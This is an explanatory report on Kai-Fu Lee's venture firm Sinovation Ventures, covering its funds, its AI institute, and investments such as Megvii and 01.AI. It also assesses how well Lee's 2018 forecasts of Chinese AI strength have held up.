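# Kai-Fu Lee's Sinovation Ventures and its investments in Chinese AI companies

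## The firm, its money and its AI institute

Sinovation Ventures is a venture capital firm in Beijing. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee founded it in September 2009 as Innovation Works and renamed it in 2016. Venture capital firms run funds that buy shares in young companies and earn their return by selling those shares, often after the company has listed on a stock exchange. Sinovation invested early in Chinese AI companies such as the facial recognition firm Megvii, and it has backed Lee's own AI company, 01.AI. Lee also became one of the best-known people telling Western audiences that China is strong in AI. Observers disagree about whether his investments made him a well-informed witness or a biased one, and the answer depends partly on how the firm makes its money and who provides it.

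Lee first became known for his research on speech recognition, as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and then at Apple. In 1998 Microsoft sent him to Beijing as the first director of the lab that became Microsoft Research Asia. The Wire China called the lab China's most prestigious training ground for software engineers in a January 2025 profile. Google hired Lee in 2005 to run its China business. When he left in September 2009, Google had about 20 percent of the Chinese search market and its local rival Baidu had 76 percent, according to figures VentureBeat cited that month.

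### From incubator to ordinary venture firm

Lee announced Innovation Works within days of leaving Google, and headlines put its funding at $115 million. Venture Capital Journal's *Ex-Googler Starts New Search* described this as commitments, led by the venture firm WI Harper. The other backers it named were YouTube co-founder Steve Chen and the heads of three Asian companies: the electronics maker Foxconn, the technology group Legend and the tutoring company New Oriental. Marbridge Daily's *Former Google China CEO Launches Start-up* (2009), summarising a Chinese newspaper, reported that Lee hoped to attract $115 million to cover five years and that $15 million had arrived. Lee also gave the smaller figure in a 2018 talk published by Sinovation Ventures, saying the first dollar fund started with only $15 million.

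Lee told VentureBeat that his original plan was to hire 100 to 150 people, mostly young engineers, and have them try about 20 ideas a year inside the company. Perhaps ten of those ideas would get seed money, the first small investment in a start-up, from a separate fund. Three to five would go on to a Series A, the first larger round, where they would also have to win over outside investors. The successful projects would then become independent companies. Lee reasoned that China had plenty of capital for mature start-ups but almost none for new ones, and that first-time founders there needed coaching and partners as much as money.

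Lee recalled in another talk published by Sinovation Ventures that many people thought combining venture capital with incubation was unsound, and that he had to fly around the world to raise $185 million. *Kai-Fu Lee Raises $180 Mil. for China Tech Incubator*, a news report from two years after the founding, gives nearly the same figure. By 2018 Lee was describing the firm as a standard venture investor, with 70 percent of its investments in Series A and Series B rounds.

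Incubation continued as a smaller business. In 2016 a Beijing company in the group, whose shares were on China's over-the-counter market for smaller firms, raised 360 million yuan to incubate start-ups, open regional incubators and build a business school for founders. Sinovation Ventures' *募集资金存放及实际使用情况的专项说明* (2019), a filing on the use of that money, shows that the company had spent less than a third of it by the end of 2018. It had spent about 7 million of the 50 million yuan planned for the business school.

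The firm introduced its new name and two new funds in September 2016. Liu (2016) reported in *Fund focus* that Lee attributed the name change to China's rise to a leading position.

### The funds and their investors

Sinovation raises money in both dollars and yuan, so that a start-up can take whichever suits its legal structure and its plans for a listing. The main funds, with yuan amounts converted to dollars, are these:

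| Year | Fund | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | First dollar fund | $180 million |
| 2012 | Second dollar fund | $275 million |
| 2012 | First yuan fund | $49 million |
| 2016 | Third dollar fund | $300 million |
| 2016 | Second yuan fund | $375 million |
| 2018 | Fourth dollar fund | $500 million |
| 2018 | AI fund in Guangzhou | $391 million |
| 2019 | Third yuan fund | $361 million |
| 2022 | Fifth dollar fund | $203 million (still raising) |

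Sinovation Ventures says it has ten funds, more than $3 billion under management and investments in over 500 companies. The nine funds in the table above add up to about $2.6 billion. Earlier totals match the table closely: China Daily (2016) reported more than $1.2 billion under management after the 2016 funds closed, and TechCrunch's *Former Google China head targets AI opportunities with new $900M Sinovation fund* gave $1.7 billion across six funds in April 2018. The firm therefore seems to have been counting the money it had raised on both dates, rather than the value of its holdings. A tenth fund and later additions to the fifth could account for the remaining $400 million or so, though the firm may also have begun counting gains on its holdings. Its stated total was already $3 billion in 2022.

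That makes Sinovation a mid-sized firm by Chinese standards. The Wire China compared it to Hongshan, formerly Sequoia Capital China, with $56 billion, and Qiming Venture Partners, with $9.5 billion. An unnamed investor in San Francisco told the magazine that Lee was "not considered a tier-one investor". But Lee said in his 2018 talk that investors who had examined the firm's record found its returns among the best in the world. He gave no rate of return, so the claim is hard to assess.

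A fund's outside investors are called its limited partners. Foxconn returned as the anchor investor in the 2016 dollar fund, according to China Economic Review's *Sinovation ventures raises $675mn in cooling environment*. Lee said that a large pension fund he met on a trip to the United States and a Spanish bank each offered $100 million for the 2018 fund. He took less from both because the fund already had more money than he had planned for.

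The Wire China, using the corporate database WireScreen, found that many of the funds' limited partners are Chinese government entities, including the finance bureau of the coastal city of Xiamen, which invested roughly $68 million. Local governments in China often invest in venture funds to attract new industries to their area. These stakes mean that Lee answers to Chinese officials as investors as well as regulators.

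### How a venture firm earns money

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, defines venture investment as buying shares in unlisted growth companies to profit mainly by selling them once the companies mature. The textbook *创业投资* ("Venture Capital") reproduces this definition. A fund earns little from dividends, and nearly all of its return comes from the difference between the price it paid for the shares and the price a later buyer pays.

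The firm that runs the fund gets its income from a yearly management fee and a share of the profit. 浙商创投's *公开转让说明书* (2015), the share prospectus of another Chinese venture firm, lists the same two sources. The usual industry terms are a fee of 2 percent of the fund and 20 percent of the profit. These figures do not come from Sinovation, whose own terms may differ.

Take a fund of $100 million on the usual terms. The firm collects $2 million a year whether or not its investments do well. Suppose the fund pays $1 million for a tenth of a start-up, which values the whole company at $10 million. Later investors put in more money in exchange for new shares, and the fund's tenth shrinks to a twentieth. If the company then lists at a value of $1 billion and the fund sells, it receives $50 million, a profit of $49 million. The firm keeps a fifth of that, $9.8 million, and the limited partners get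 the rest. If buyers value the company at only $100 million, the same shares fetch $5 million and the firm's cut is $800,000. (In practice the firm usually takes its cut only after the fund as a whole has paid its limited partners back.)

A start-up with the same engineers, products and customers can be worth more or less depending on how much later buyers believe it will earn. Before it lists on a stock exchange, its valuation is based on the price paid by the most recent investors, who may have bought only a small stake. Lee was reporting valuations of this kind when he said in 2018 that six of the firm's companies had passed $1 billion in value during the previous year.

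Confidence in Chinese AI increases Sinovation's income by raising the price of shares its funds already hold and by making new limited partners easier to find. Lee described the second effect. When he was raising money in 2012, he visited 13 European cities and met 15 investors but raised very little, partly because Europeans had little faith in the Chinese market. In 2018, he had more money than he wanted after two meetings. He credited the firm's record and its AI institute, but also investors' optimism about China and their enthusiasm for AI.

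A fund that still has money to invest, however, benefits from low prices. Enthusiasm for Chinese AI in 2018 raised the value of older stakes but also made new ones more expensive. Over its life, a fund benefits more from high prices, because it eventually has to sell every stake it buys.

### The AI institute

Sinovation set up its Artificial Intelligence Institute in September 2016, with Lee as its head. According to Sinovation's page about it, the institute would connect scientific discovery with practical use. It would build reusable AI software, train young engineers, do research with commercial potential, advise established companies and start new ones.

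In a 2018 talk, Lee spoke more frankly about how the institute helped the funds. Its engineers and students, then numbering more than 160, could check whether a start-up's technology worked before the firm invested, and they brought in friends who were starting companies. They could also help a portfolio company that had plenty of data but could not recruit AI engineers. Lee said the institute also helped with fundraising, because the limited partners saw it as an unusual advantage.

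Training is its best-documented activity. DeeCamp, a summer programme for students with some background in computing, began in 2017 and ran seven times by the firm's count. In April 2018 Lee added a programme for university teachers and students, and Simonite (2018), in *Ex-Google Executive Opens a School for AI, with China's Help*, reported that the Chinese government and leading North American computer scientists were helping him. How many of the people it trained went on to work in AI is unclear. (Lee also became president of the Beijing Frontier International AI Research Institute in early 2018. That was a separate body, though Yicai Global reported that Sinovation would manage one of its three innovation centres.)

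The institute's research is harder to assess because its page presents research as an aim and gives no results. The firm has listed a chief scientist, Ming Zhou, and research centres in Nanjing and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong.

The same page credits the institute with seven companies, among them 01.AI, the language-software firm Langboat and AInnovation, which sells AI systems to manufacturers and banks. AInnovation is the best documented of them. Sinovation Ventures' *半年度报告* (2019), the half-year report of the group's traded Beijing company, records that this company set up AInnovation as a subsidiary in March 2018 and that AInnovation's customers included Nestlé, Carlsberg and several Chinese banks. The institute's executive dean, Wang Yonggang, was a co-founder, according to his biography in Sinovation Ventures' *人工智能工程院团队*. AInnovation later listed in Hong Kong. Its annual results,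 *截至2024年12月31日止年度業績公告* (2025), show revenue rising from 462 million yuan in 2020 to 1.75 billion in 2023, then falling to 1.22 billion in 2024, with a loss in every year from 2020 to 2024.

The institute has most likely been dormant since about 2023, and Lee's own effort has probably moved to 01.AI. In March 2023 Lee was still speaking as the institute's head, at an event in Sinovation Ventures' Beijing office on what he called "AI 2.0". He started 01.AI that same month. By mid-2026 the menu of the firm's website no longer listed the institute but still listed 01.AI. The firm's staff page still named Lee as the institute's president, with five staff members and advisers under him, but such pages easily go out of date. In August, Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) introduced Lee as chief executive of 01.AI and chairman of Sinovation, without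 mentioning the institute.

### The retreat from the United States

In 2013, Sinovation became one of the first Chinese venture firms to open an office in Silicon Valley. It offered to help American start-ups enter the Chinese market. Its American business stayed small. Lee told TechCrunch in April 2018 that about 90 percent of the firm's investments were in China, and that in the United States "we have a ways to go" before anyone would count it among the top investors.

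Accounts differ on the year the office closed. The Wire China dates the closure to 2018, while CNBC reported it on 14 May 2019, the firmest date for when it became public. TechCrunch still described the firm as operating in the United States in late April 2018, so the office must have closed within about a year after that. The reason is undisputed. Lee blamed tension between the Chinese and US governments, and the trade war had made it hard for a Chinese firm to get into American deals.

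In 2021 Sinovation sold its whole US portfolio, about 30 start-ups, to an American venture firm, according to a report by The Information cited in The Wire China. The sale made Sinovation's returns depend almost entirely on its Chinese companies. Some of its non-Chinese companies have nonetheless faced scrutiny in the United States because of their link to Lee.

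## The investments in Chinese AI companies and what became of them

Megvii is the best documented of Sinovation's AI investments because it twice filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. Neither IPO took place. Several other AI companies that Sinovation backed did list, and Lee's own company, 01.AI, hopes to list in 2027.

### Megvii's growth and losses

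Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, graduates of an elite computer science programme at Tsinghua University, founded Megvii in October 2011. Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored faces. It can check a face against one stored face to confirm a customer's identity for a payment, or against many to pick out a person in camera footage. Megvii opened its software to outside developers in 2012 and later supplied phone makers with security and photography features. It began selling cameras for cities in 2015 and moved into warehouse robots in 2017, according to Megvii's *招股说明书* (2021), its prospectus for a listing in Shanghai.

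Sinovation invested an undisclosed sum in Megvii's Series A round in 2013 and invested more the next year, according to The Wire China. By 2021 a fund still under the firm's old name, Innovation Works Development Fund, held 17,638,990 Megvii shares, or 1.23 percent of the company. The e-commerce group Alibaba and its payments affiliate Ant together held 29.4 percent. Sinovation's stake was almost certainly larger in 2013, before later rounds diluted it, and the fund may also have sold some shares.

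According to the prospectus, a shareholder transferred its Megvii shares to its own parent company in September 2020 for the equivalent of $2.85 each, adjusted for a later share split. At that price, Sinovation's stake was worth about $50 million and the whole company $4.1 billion. But no outside buyer was involved, and the total was almost exactly $10 million, which suggests that the parent took over the original investment at cost.

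Megvii's revenue grew from 67.8 million yuan in 2016 to 1.42 billion in 2018, according to the company's Hong Kong filing, as reported in PYMNTS's *Megvii AI Startup Files For Hong Kong IPO*. Public safety and traffic systems for government agencies and other clients brought in 73 percent of revenue in the first half of 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*, and less than 5 percent of revenue came from outside mainland China.

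The Shanghai prospectus states research spending both in yuan and as a percentage of revenue, which implies lower revenue figures of 854 million yuan in 2018, 1.26 billion in 2019 and 1.39 billion in 2020. *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology* (Sun, 2024) gives 8.54 billion, 12.6 billion and 13.91 billion for the same years. These are ten times too high, probably because of an error in converting from the units of ten thousand yuan that Chinese accounts use.

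Megvii most likely changed how it counted revenue between its Hong Kong and Shanghai filings. The Hong Kong filing reported two-thirds more revenue for 2018 than the Shanghai one. It also reported 949 million yuan for the first half of 2019. If the Shanghai total for that year used the same method, revenue for the second half would have been only about 310 million.

The Shanghai prospectus gives these results, in millions of yuan except for the margin:

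| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (calculated from research spending) | 854 | 1,260 | 1,391 |
| Net loss | 2,800 | 6,639 | 3,327 |
| Net loss without revaluing preferred shares | 532 | 1,262 | 1,405 |
| Cash used in operations | 747 | 1,591 | 1,033 |
| Gross margin | 62% | 43% | 33% |

Megvii's net losses make the business look worse than it was. Its investors held preferred shares, which they could convert into ordinary shares or, under some conditions, return for cash, so Megvii recorded these shares as a debt. When the company's estimated value rose, so did the debt, and Megvii had to book the increase as a loss.

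Even without this effect, the loss more than doubled in two years. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of sales, fell by almost half. Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) reported that Megvii made an adjusted profit of 33 million yuan in the first half of 2019, but the Shanghai figures show a large loss for the full year.

Megvii's customers were also slow to pay. At the end of 2020 they owed it 899 million yuan, almost eight months of revenue. About 285 million of that was for a single project in the city of Liaocheng, and Megvii held 25 percent of the buyer.

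### Two failed listings

Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong on 25 August 2019, three months after raising $750 million from investors including Bank of China and a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority. Press estimates of the planned share sale ranged from $500 million to $1 billion, according to TechNode (2019). CNN (2019) noted that Megvii would be the first Chinese AI company on the exchange. In October the US Commerce Department put Megvii on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence, over its alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs. The Hong Kong application lapsed six months after the filing. Megvii had said it could revive the application with updated accounts but never submitted them, as Song reported in *AI unicorn Megvii shifts to Shanghai's Star Market*.

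Megvii turned instead to the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It hoped to raise more than 6 billion yuan (about $836 million) by selling depositary receipts, certificates that trade in Shanghai and represent shares in a company registered abroad, in this case Megvii's Cayman Islands parent. The application passed the exchange's review in September 2021 and then waited for registration, the last official approval. Megvii suspended the application in March 2023 and updated its accounts, and the exchange restarted the process that July, according to Liao (2023), in *Alibaba-Backed AI Startup Megvii Revives Shanghai IPO Dreams*. The application was never approved, and Megvii withdrew it in late 2024 (Strom, *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market*).

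The long wait probably also hurt Megvii. *旷视科技就这么没了* (2026) ("Megvii Is Just Gone"), a column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, argues that the pending application kept Megvii from raising new money or changing its business just as ChatGPT was redirecting the industry. But the immediate reason for withdrawing may have been Yin's new position at another company. In November 2024 he became chairman of Lifan Technology, a listed vehicle maker in Chongqing, and Sun reported that exchange rules barred him from chairing both companies.

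Lifan has since become Qianli Technology, and in January 2026 Yin also became chairman of StepFun, a developer of AI models. Tang separated Megvii's warehouse robot business from the company in 2024 and founded a robotics start-up, Dexmal, in March 2025. Dexmal bought the warehouse business in June 2026. According to the TMTPost column, Dexmal is worth about 5 billion yuan, and Alibaba has probably lost nearly everything it put into Megvii. Alibaba later invested in Dexmal as well. The column does not list Sinovation among Dexmal's investors, and owning Megvii shares does not give an investor a stake in its founders' later companies.

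Megvii still exists, and its chairman and chief executive is now Zhao Kang. He described its current business at a conference in Zhengzhou in July 2026, as reported in 环球网's *旷视科技董事长兼CEO赵康：TMF决定物理世界AI场景的纵深* (2026). Megvii sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for industrial safety and quality inspection. One agent turns a site's safety rules into automatic checks, raises an alarm when someone breaks a rule, creates a work order and tracks it until the problem is fixed. The software runs on chips from the Chinese company Hygon. Zhao said joint work with Hygon had raised the number of construction jobs one agent could watch at once from four to ten. He gave no revenue or profit figures.

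### The companies that listed

4Paradigm sells software that helps companies make decisions from their own data, for instance by predicting which bank transactions are fraudulent. Sinovation Ventures calls it an early-stage investment and announced the company's Hong Kong listing in October 2023. 4Paradigm is also on the US Entity List, according to The Wire China. The US added it in March 2023, six months before its shares began trading, so US sanctions do not by themselves rule out a Hong Kong IPO. Megvii's greater dependence on public safety work may have made its own listing harder.

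Sinovation set up AInnovation itself, and the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2022, with a maximum offer price of HK$27.30 a share. The IPO gave Sinovation's holding a market price, but AInnovation was still losing money in 2024.

WeRide, which develops self-driving vehicles, listed on Nasdaq in October 2024. The Wire China names it among more than 20 Sinovation companies that have reached a value of $1 billion, but does not give the size of Sinovation's stake. The magazine's other examples are Megvii, the photo app maker Meitu and the bike-sharing company Mobike. At least some of Sinovation's best-known successes came from China's boom in mobile apps, so they are weak evidence that its AI investments did well.

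### 01.AI

Lee started 01.AI in March 2023 to build large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. One of its models, Yi-34B, was open for others to use and build on. Sinovation backed the company. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* that 01.AI passed a valuation of $1 billion within six months of its formal founding that May. The Wire China attributes the $1 billion figure to Lee and reports that 01.AI had raised $300 million from Alibaba and others by January 2025.

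Lee had presented 01.AI as a company that would do everything itself, including training models, running the computing systems and writing the applications. On 2 January 2025, 01.AI announced that most of its infrastructure staff and most of its staff for pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of making a language model, would move to Alibaba. The two companies also set up a joint laboratory to develop models for Alibaba's business customers. At the lowest point, a third of 01.AI's desks were empty, according to *李开复内部讲话* (2026), a report by the Chinese business site Huxiu on a speech Lee gave to his staff.

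Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that Lee conceded the model race after DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry. But the move to Alibaba came 18 days before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. R1 could at most have reinforced Lee's decision, though a strong earlier model that DeepSeek released in late December 2024 may have influenced it.

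In a June 2026 interview with Huxiu, *对话李开复*, Lee explained that competition in basic models depends on resources and only a few companies can win it. He asked how much money 01.AI would need to come first and how likely it was to succeed. He saw no better prospects in consumer apps, because the big internet companies control the traffic, or in ordinary business projects in China, which were often too small to be worth the effort.

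01.AI now wants to be China's equivalent of Palantir, the American company that combines data for governments and large businesses and helps them act on it. Its main product, which Lee calls Boss AI, combines a large organisation's scattered data so that its managers can ask questions and get immediate answers. For the underlying models, 01.AI mostly adapts other companies' Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In September 2026 it stopped offering models through its public platform.

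Lee does much of the selling himself. He told Huxiu that he had met more than 100 chief executives in a year, including 30 in two days in Switzerland. He sits on Kazakhstan's AI development council, and 01.AI is helping to build AI systems there. The company also has a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group that uses AI in chicken and egg farming. About half of 01.AI's revenue comes from outside China.

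01.AI signed orders worth 500 million yuan in 2025 and had audited revenue of 250 million. By May 2026 its orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan, and Lee aimed to break even that year. Orders become revenue only as the company delivers the work, so revenue is the better measure of its current size. If half of the 2026 orders became revenue within the year, as in 2025, 01.AI would take in about 750 million yuan.

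*一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？* ("Can an Old God of the AI Era Make Money by Changing His Coat?"), a July 2026 commentary that Huxiu republished, casts doubt on whether this can last. It argues that customers are buying because they trust Lee personally, and that much of the work is custom-made and hard to reuse for the next client. It warns that 01.AI could face the slow payments and limited growth that held back Megvii's generation of AI companies. Megvii's unpaid bills in 2020 partly support the comparison. In its favour, 01.AI no longer has to pay for pre-training and employs only about 240 people, while Megvii had 2,899 at the end of 2020.

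01.AI's former rivals have reached much higher valuations. Zhipu and MiniMax, which kept training their own models, listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, and each passed 100 billion yuan in value. Moonshot was valued at $50 billion by October, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026). That is 50 times 01.AI's last known valuation. Lee may have been right that 01.AI could not afford to compete, but investors in the companies that kept competing have so far done far better on paper.

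Lee wants to list 01.AI in Hong Kong in 2027, after raising one more private funding round and restructuring its offshore holding company. Chang (2026) also reports this plan in *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot*. On 28 October 2026 the company signed a deal worth hundreds of millions of yuan with state-backed investors in Hangzhou and the city's Linping district. In return, 01.AI will set up its headquarters in Linping and a base there to help businesses adopt AI. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) gives no valuation for the deal, so it is unclear whether 01.AI is still worth $1 billion.

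### What is known about returns

Sinovation's limited partners receive no cash from a high valuation until a fund sells its shares. The most useful measure would be the cash each fund has paid out to its limited partners divided by the cash they have put in. Sinovation publishes its total assets and number of companies, but not this ratio or a rate of return.

The roughly $50 million stake in Megvii shows how much can depend on the missing information. If the stake belonged to Sinovation's first dollar fund, as the fund's name suggests, it was equal to more than a quarter of the $180 million that fund had raised. Sinovation may have sold some Megvii shares at a good price before 2021, or it may have sold none. (The Wire China's figure of $30 billion for Megvii's value in January 2025 is probably a mistake for 30 billion yuan, the company's valuation in 2019, or a little over $4 billion.)

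Any shares that Sinovation still holds could be worth much less than 1.23 percent of Megvii's current sale price. Under the terms described in the prospectus, if Megvii is sold or wound up, investors from the latest rounds are paid first and Series A investors are paid last among the preferred shareholders. The last round before the Hong Kong filing alone raised $750 million, and a sale for less than the later investors put in could leave the earliest ones with nothing. An IPO would have ended these priority rights, so the failed listings were especially costly for early investors like Sinovation.

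4Paradigm, AInnovation and WeRide are better prospects because their shares trade on an exchange, but Sinovation's return still depends on how many shares it held, what it paid for them and when it sold. Lee claimed in 2018 that the firm's returns were among the best in the world. That was before any of the three had listed and before Megvii's first IPO failed, so his claim is not evidence of how the AI investments turned out.

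## Lee's case that China is strong in AI, and how it has held up

Lee published *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* in September 2018. It reached number six on the New York Times bestseller list, and US senators read advance copies, according to The Wire China. Lee argued that China would catch up with the United States in AI within about five years and probably pass it, because China was better placed to apply a technology that others had invented.

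### The argument

Lee started from deep learning, a method in which software learns to recognise patterns from very large numbers of examples. In *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) called deep learning the only true breakthrough in 60 years of AI research. He saw later successes, from playing the board game Go to reading medical scans, as the same method applied to new tasks. He concluded that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which companies apply known methods.

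Lee argued that brilliant researchers matter less in such an age. He compared AI to electricity, which thousands of engineers could use to build useful devices once Edison had harnessed it, even if they lacked his originality. AI methods were public, so a few mid-level engineers with much more data would usually beat a world-class expert with less, as Yin explained in *Book review* (2020). A better product would also attract more users, whose activity would provide data to improve it further.

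Data was the most important advantage Lee saw in China. At a New York event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent. It also learned three to four times as much about each user, he said, because people in China did nearly everything on their phones. Multiplying the two gives nine to 16 times as much data, and Lee settled on ten. *The Era of AI* (Lee, 2020), a slide presentation of the same argument, put China's lead at 10 to 1 in food deliveries, 50 to 1 in mobile payments and 300 to 1 in shared bike rides.

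Lee conceded that the United States had ten times as many of the thousand or so top AI experts as China. He thought China had more of the next 100,000 and far more of the next million, enough "to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI".

China's entrepreneurs had also come through a much rougher market. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *Kai-Fu Lee Says U.S. Tech Companies Aren’t Ready for Chinese AI*, one of Lee's examples was Wang Xing, who copied Facebook, Twitter and Groupon before succeeding with the delivery company Meituan. The Chinese government also let companies try unproven technology and dealt with problems later. Lee played down the role of state money. He said the main effect of the government's 2017 AI plan was to make banks and other customers more willing to buy AI software, and that Sinovation's companies sold a lot more as a result.

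Lee trusted his own view because he had "seen AI from all around", as a researcher, product developer and investor. He thought Silicon Valley dismissed Chinese companies as copycats and so missed half of what there was to learn. The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018) described Sinovation as an investor in both China and the United States, but Lee told the New York audience that the firm was "basically investing exclusively in China". His inside knowledge of big American technology companies came mostly from his time at Apple, Microsoft and Google, which ended in 2009, before they took up deep learning on a large scale.

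Some of the book's examples came from Sinovation's own portfolio, including the bike-sharing company Mobike and the lending app Smart Finance. Smart Finance decides in about two seconds whether to lend someone money, using data from the applicant's phone, including its remaining battery charge. In his slides, Lee also listed Sinovation's AI companies as evidence of China's strength, valued at a total of $21 billion on one slide and $23 billion on another. About $15 billion of this came from a single maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines and chips, whose success had little to do with Chinese data.

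### The forecast

Lee divided AI into four kinds and estimated the balance between the United States and China in each, in 2018 and five years later. The table gives the American share first.

| Kind of AI | What it does | 2018 | 2023 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Chooses content and advertisements from users' clicks | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | Finds patterns in company records, such as who repays loans | 90–10 | 70–30 |
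| Perception AI | Senses the physical world through cameras and microphones | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI | Drives vehicles and moves robots | 90–10 | 50–50 |

Lee's numbers are less precise than they look because he did not tie them to any measure such as revenue or accuracy. Later events can therefore confirm the direction of a forecast but not its size. The economist Preston McAfee, who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, recommended the book warmly but complained that Lee stressed the importance of data and then made forecasts without any (McAfee, in *Review of AI Superpowers*).

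Lee's timetable also varied with the occasion. He told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2018 that China had "more or less caught up in AI". In New York he said China was making more money from AI but its technology was still substantially behind. Chandler (2018), in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, took the book to mean that China would overtake the United States within a decade. *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, a news item on the NYU Tandon School of Engineering website, reported that China could pull ahead in business AI in as few as two years. This two-year estimate is hard to reconcile with the book, or with Lee's estimate in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence* that the US lead in business AI would last "five years or longer".

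Lee's forecast for business AI has held up best. The United States was still ahead in 2023, and Lee still thought so in 2025. Perception AI probably went roughly as he expected, at least in how widely China used it, though heavy use of facial recognition did not make Megvii profitable. In autonomous AI, both countries had driverless taxis on some city streets by 2023, but it is hard to confirm that they were evenly matched. McAfee was right to doubt Lee's suggestion that Uber could do without drivers in a couple of years. Internet AI is also hard to judge because the Chinese company ByteDance succeeded worldwide with TikTok, but Google and Meta remained enormous.

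The table's bigger problem is that it omits large language models, which fit none of its four categories and became the centre of the industry before the five years ended.

### Is more data an advantage?

The more data of one kind a company has, the less additional data of that kind usually helps. Suppose a system's error rate falls by a fifth each time its data grows tenfold. A system that starts with a 10 percent error rate would reach 8 percent with ten times the data and 6.4 percent with a hundred times. Deep learning systems typically improve in this pattern, though the rate varies by task.

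McAfee objected that the value of data depends on the task. A labelled photo of the Golden Gate Bridge is nearly as useful after 50 years as when it was new, so a company that already has enough photos gains little from more. Data about news loses half its value in less than a day. He agreed with Lee about web search, where people constantly look for new things and the company that sees the most searches learns about them first. For classifying photos or answering customers' questions, he thought a lack of data was less likely to hold a company back.

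He also doubted that China's lead in payments was worth much. Visa handled transactions on a similar scale to WeChat Pay. Most Chinese payment records belonged to WeChat Pay and Alipay, so a start-up could not train its software on those records without a deal with the owner of one of those services.

Data from one country may not help much in another, either. IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* asked Lee whether Tencent, which owns WeChat, had more data than Google. Lee replied that Google probably had more users, but that Tencent knew more about each of its users, who were also more alike. He said Google's data from Estonia might not help it in India. This is a reasonable defence of Tencent's position inside China, but it weakens Lee's prediction that Chinese companies would do well in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East, where Chinese data would presumably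 also be of limited use.

Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese AI then at Oxford, thought that Western accounts exaggerated China's strength because they rarely compared it with other countries'. He told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that commentators emphasized a Chinese database of more than a billion facial images, but few mentioned that the FBI could search more than 640 million. Ding also disputed the idea that Chinese people do not value privacy. He said they worried about companies losing or misusing their data, even if they had less protection from the state.

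Large language models have weakened Lee's data argument more than any of its critics have. In his slides, Lee listed accurate labelling and a single domain, or type of task, among the conditions for successful AI, but the first stage of training a language model requires neither. Developers train the model to predict the next word in text on every subject, and the right answer is already in the text. Data on bike rides and food orders is of little use for this, and much of the best text is on the public web, where developers in any country can collect it. Lee's argument may still hold for recommending videos or approving loans, but most people no longer judge who is ahead in AI by these tasks.

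### Engineers, entrepreneurs and government

Lee's prediction that China would lead in the number of competent engineers has held up better, though some of the evidence for it was weak. Sinovation had found that authors with Chinese names wrote 43 percent of papers in leading AI journals and conferences in 2015, up from 23 percent in 2006. But many people with Chinese names work at American universities and companies, so the count is a poor measure of China's own workforce. Ding pointed out that there was no standard way to count AI workers and that some who claimed AI skills had only a technical certificate. Still, by 2025 China was producing nearly half of the world's AI talent, according to the research group MacroPolo, including many of the best researchers.

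McAfee thought Lee was wrong to see brutal competition as a strength. He argued that companies that win through fraud and dirty tricks tend to stay dishonest. He also noted that Chinese internet companies had done poorly abroad, which would be odd if competition at home had made them so strong. Lee now has the stronger case on this last point, because by early 2025 TikTok and the shopping apps Temu and Shein had won large numbers of users in the West.

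The government proved less dependable than Lee had suggested. In 2023 he acknowledged that China's internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted. Regulators had stopped them from crushing smaller rivals, and a new privacy law restricted what they could do with personal data. Developers of language models must also get permission before releasing one to the public. The state still supports AI, but it has stopped letting companies try almost anything and sorting out the problems afterwards.

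Lee's claim about funding has held up worst. One of his slides was titled "China's AI Capital Leads the World", and in 2017 Chinese companies did receive nearly half of all funding for AI start-ups. In 2025, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the website *US vs China*, which draws on Stanford's AI Index for 2026. The figures for the two years do not measure quite the same thing, but that difference cannot explain such a large change.

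### The breakthrough Lee thought unlikely

Lee told the New York audience that his argument assumed there would be no "deep learning 2.0" and that this assumption "may very well be wrong". If another breakthrough came, the United States would probably lead. According to *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018), Lee said in a Shanghai talk that the United States could regain the lead only through a new American breakthrough, and put the odds at less than 10 percent.

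OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and American companies took a clear lead. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, told The Wire China in January 2025 that Lee's prediction seemed premature and that the United States was dominating in both research and products. China's AI sector was then a quarter the size of America's and about as large as Britain's, according to data from the company Glass.AI.

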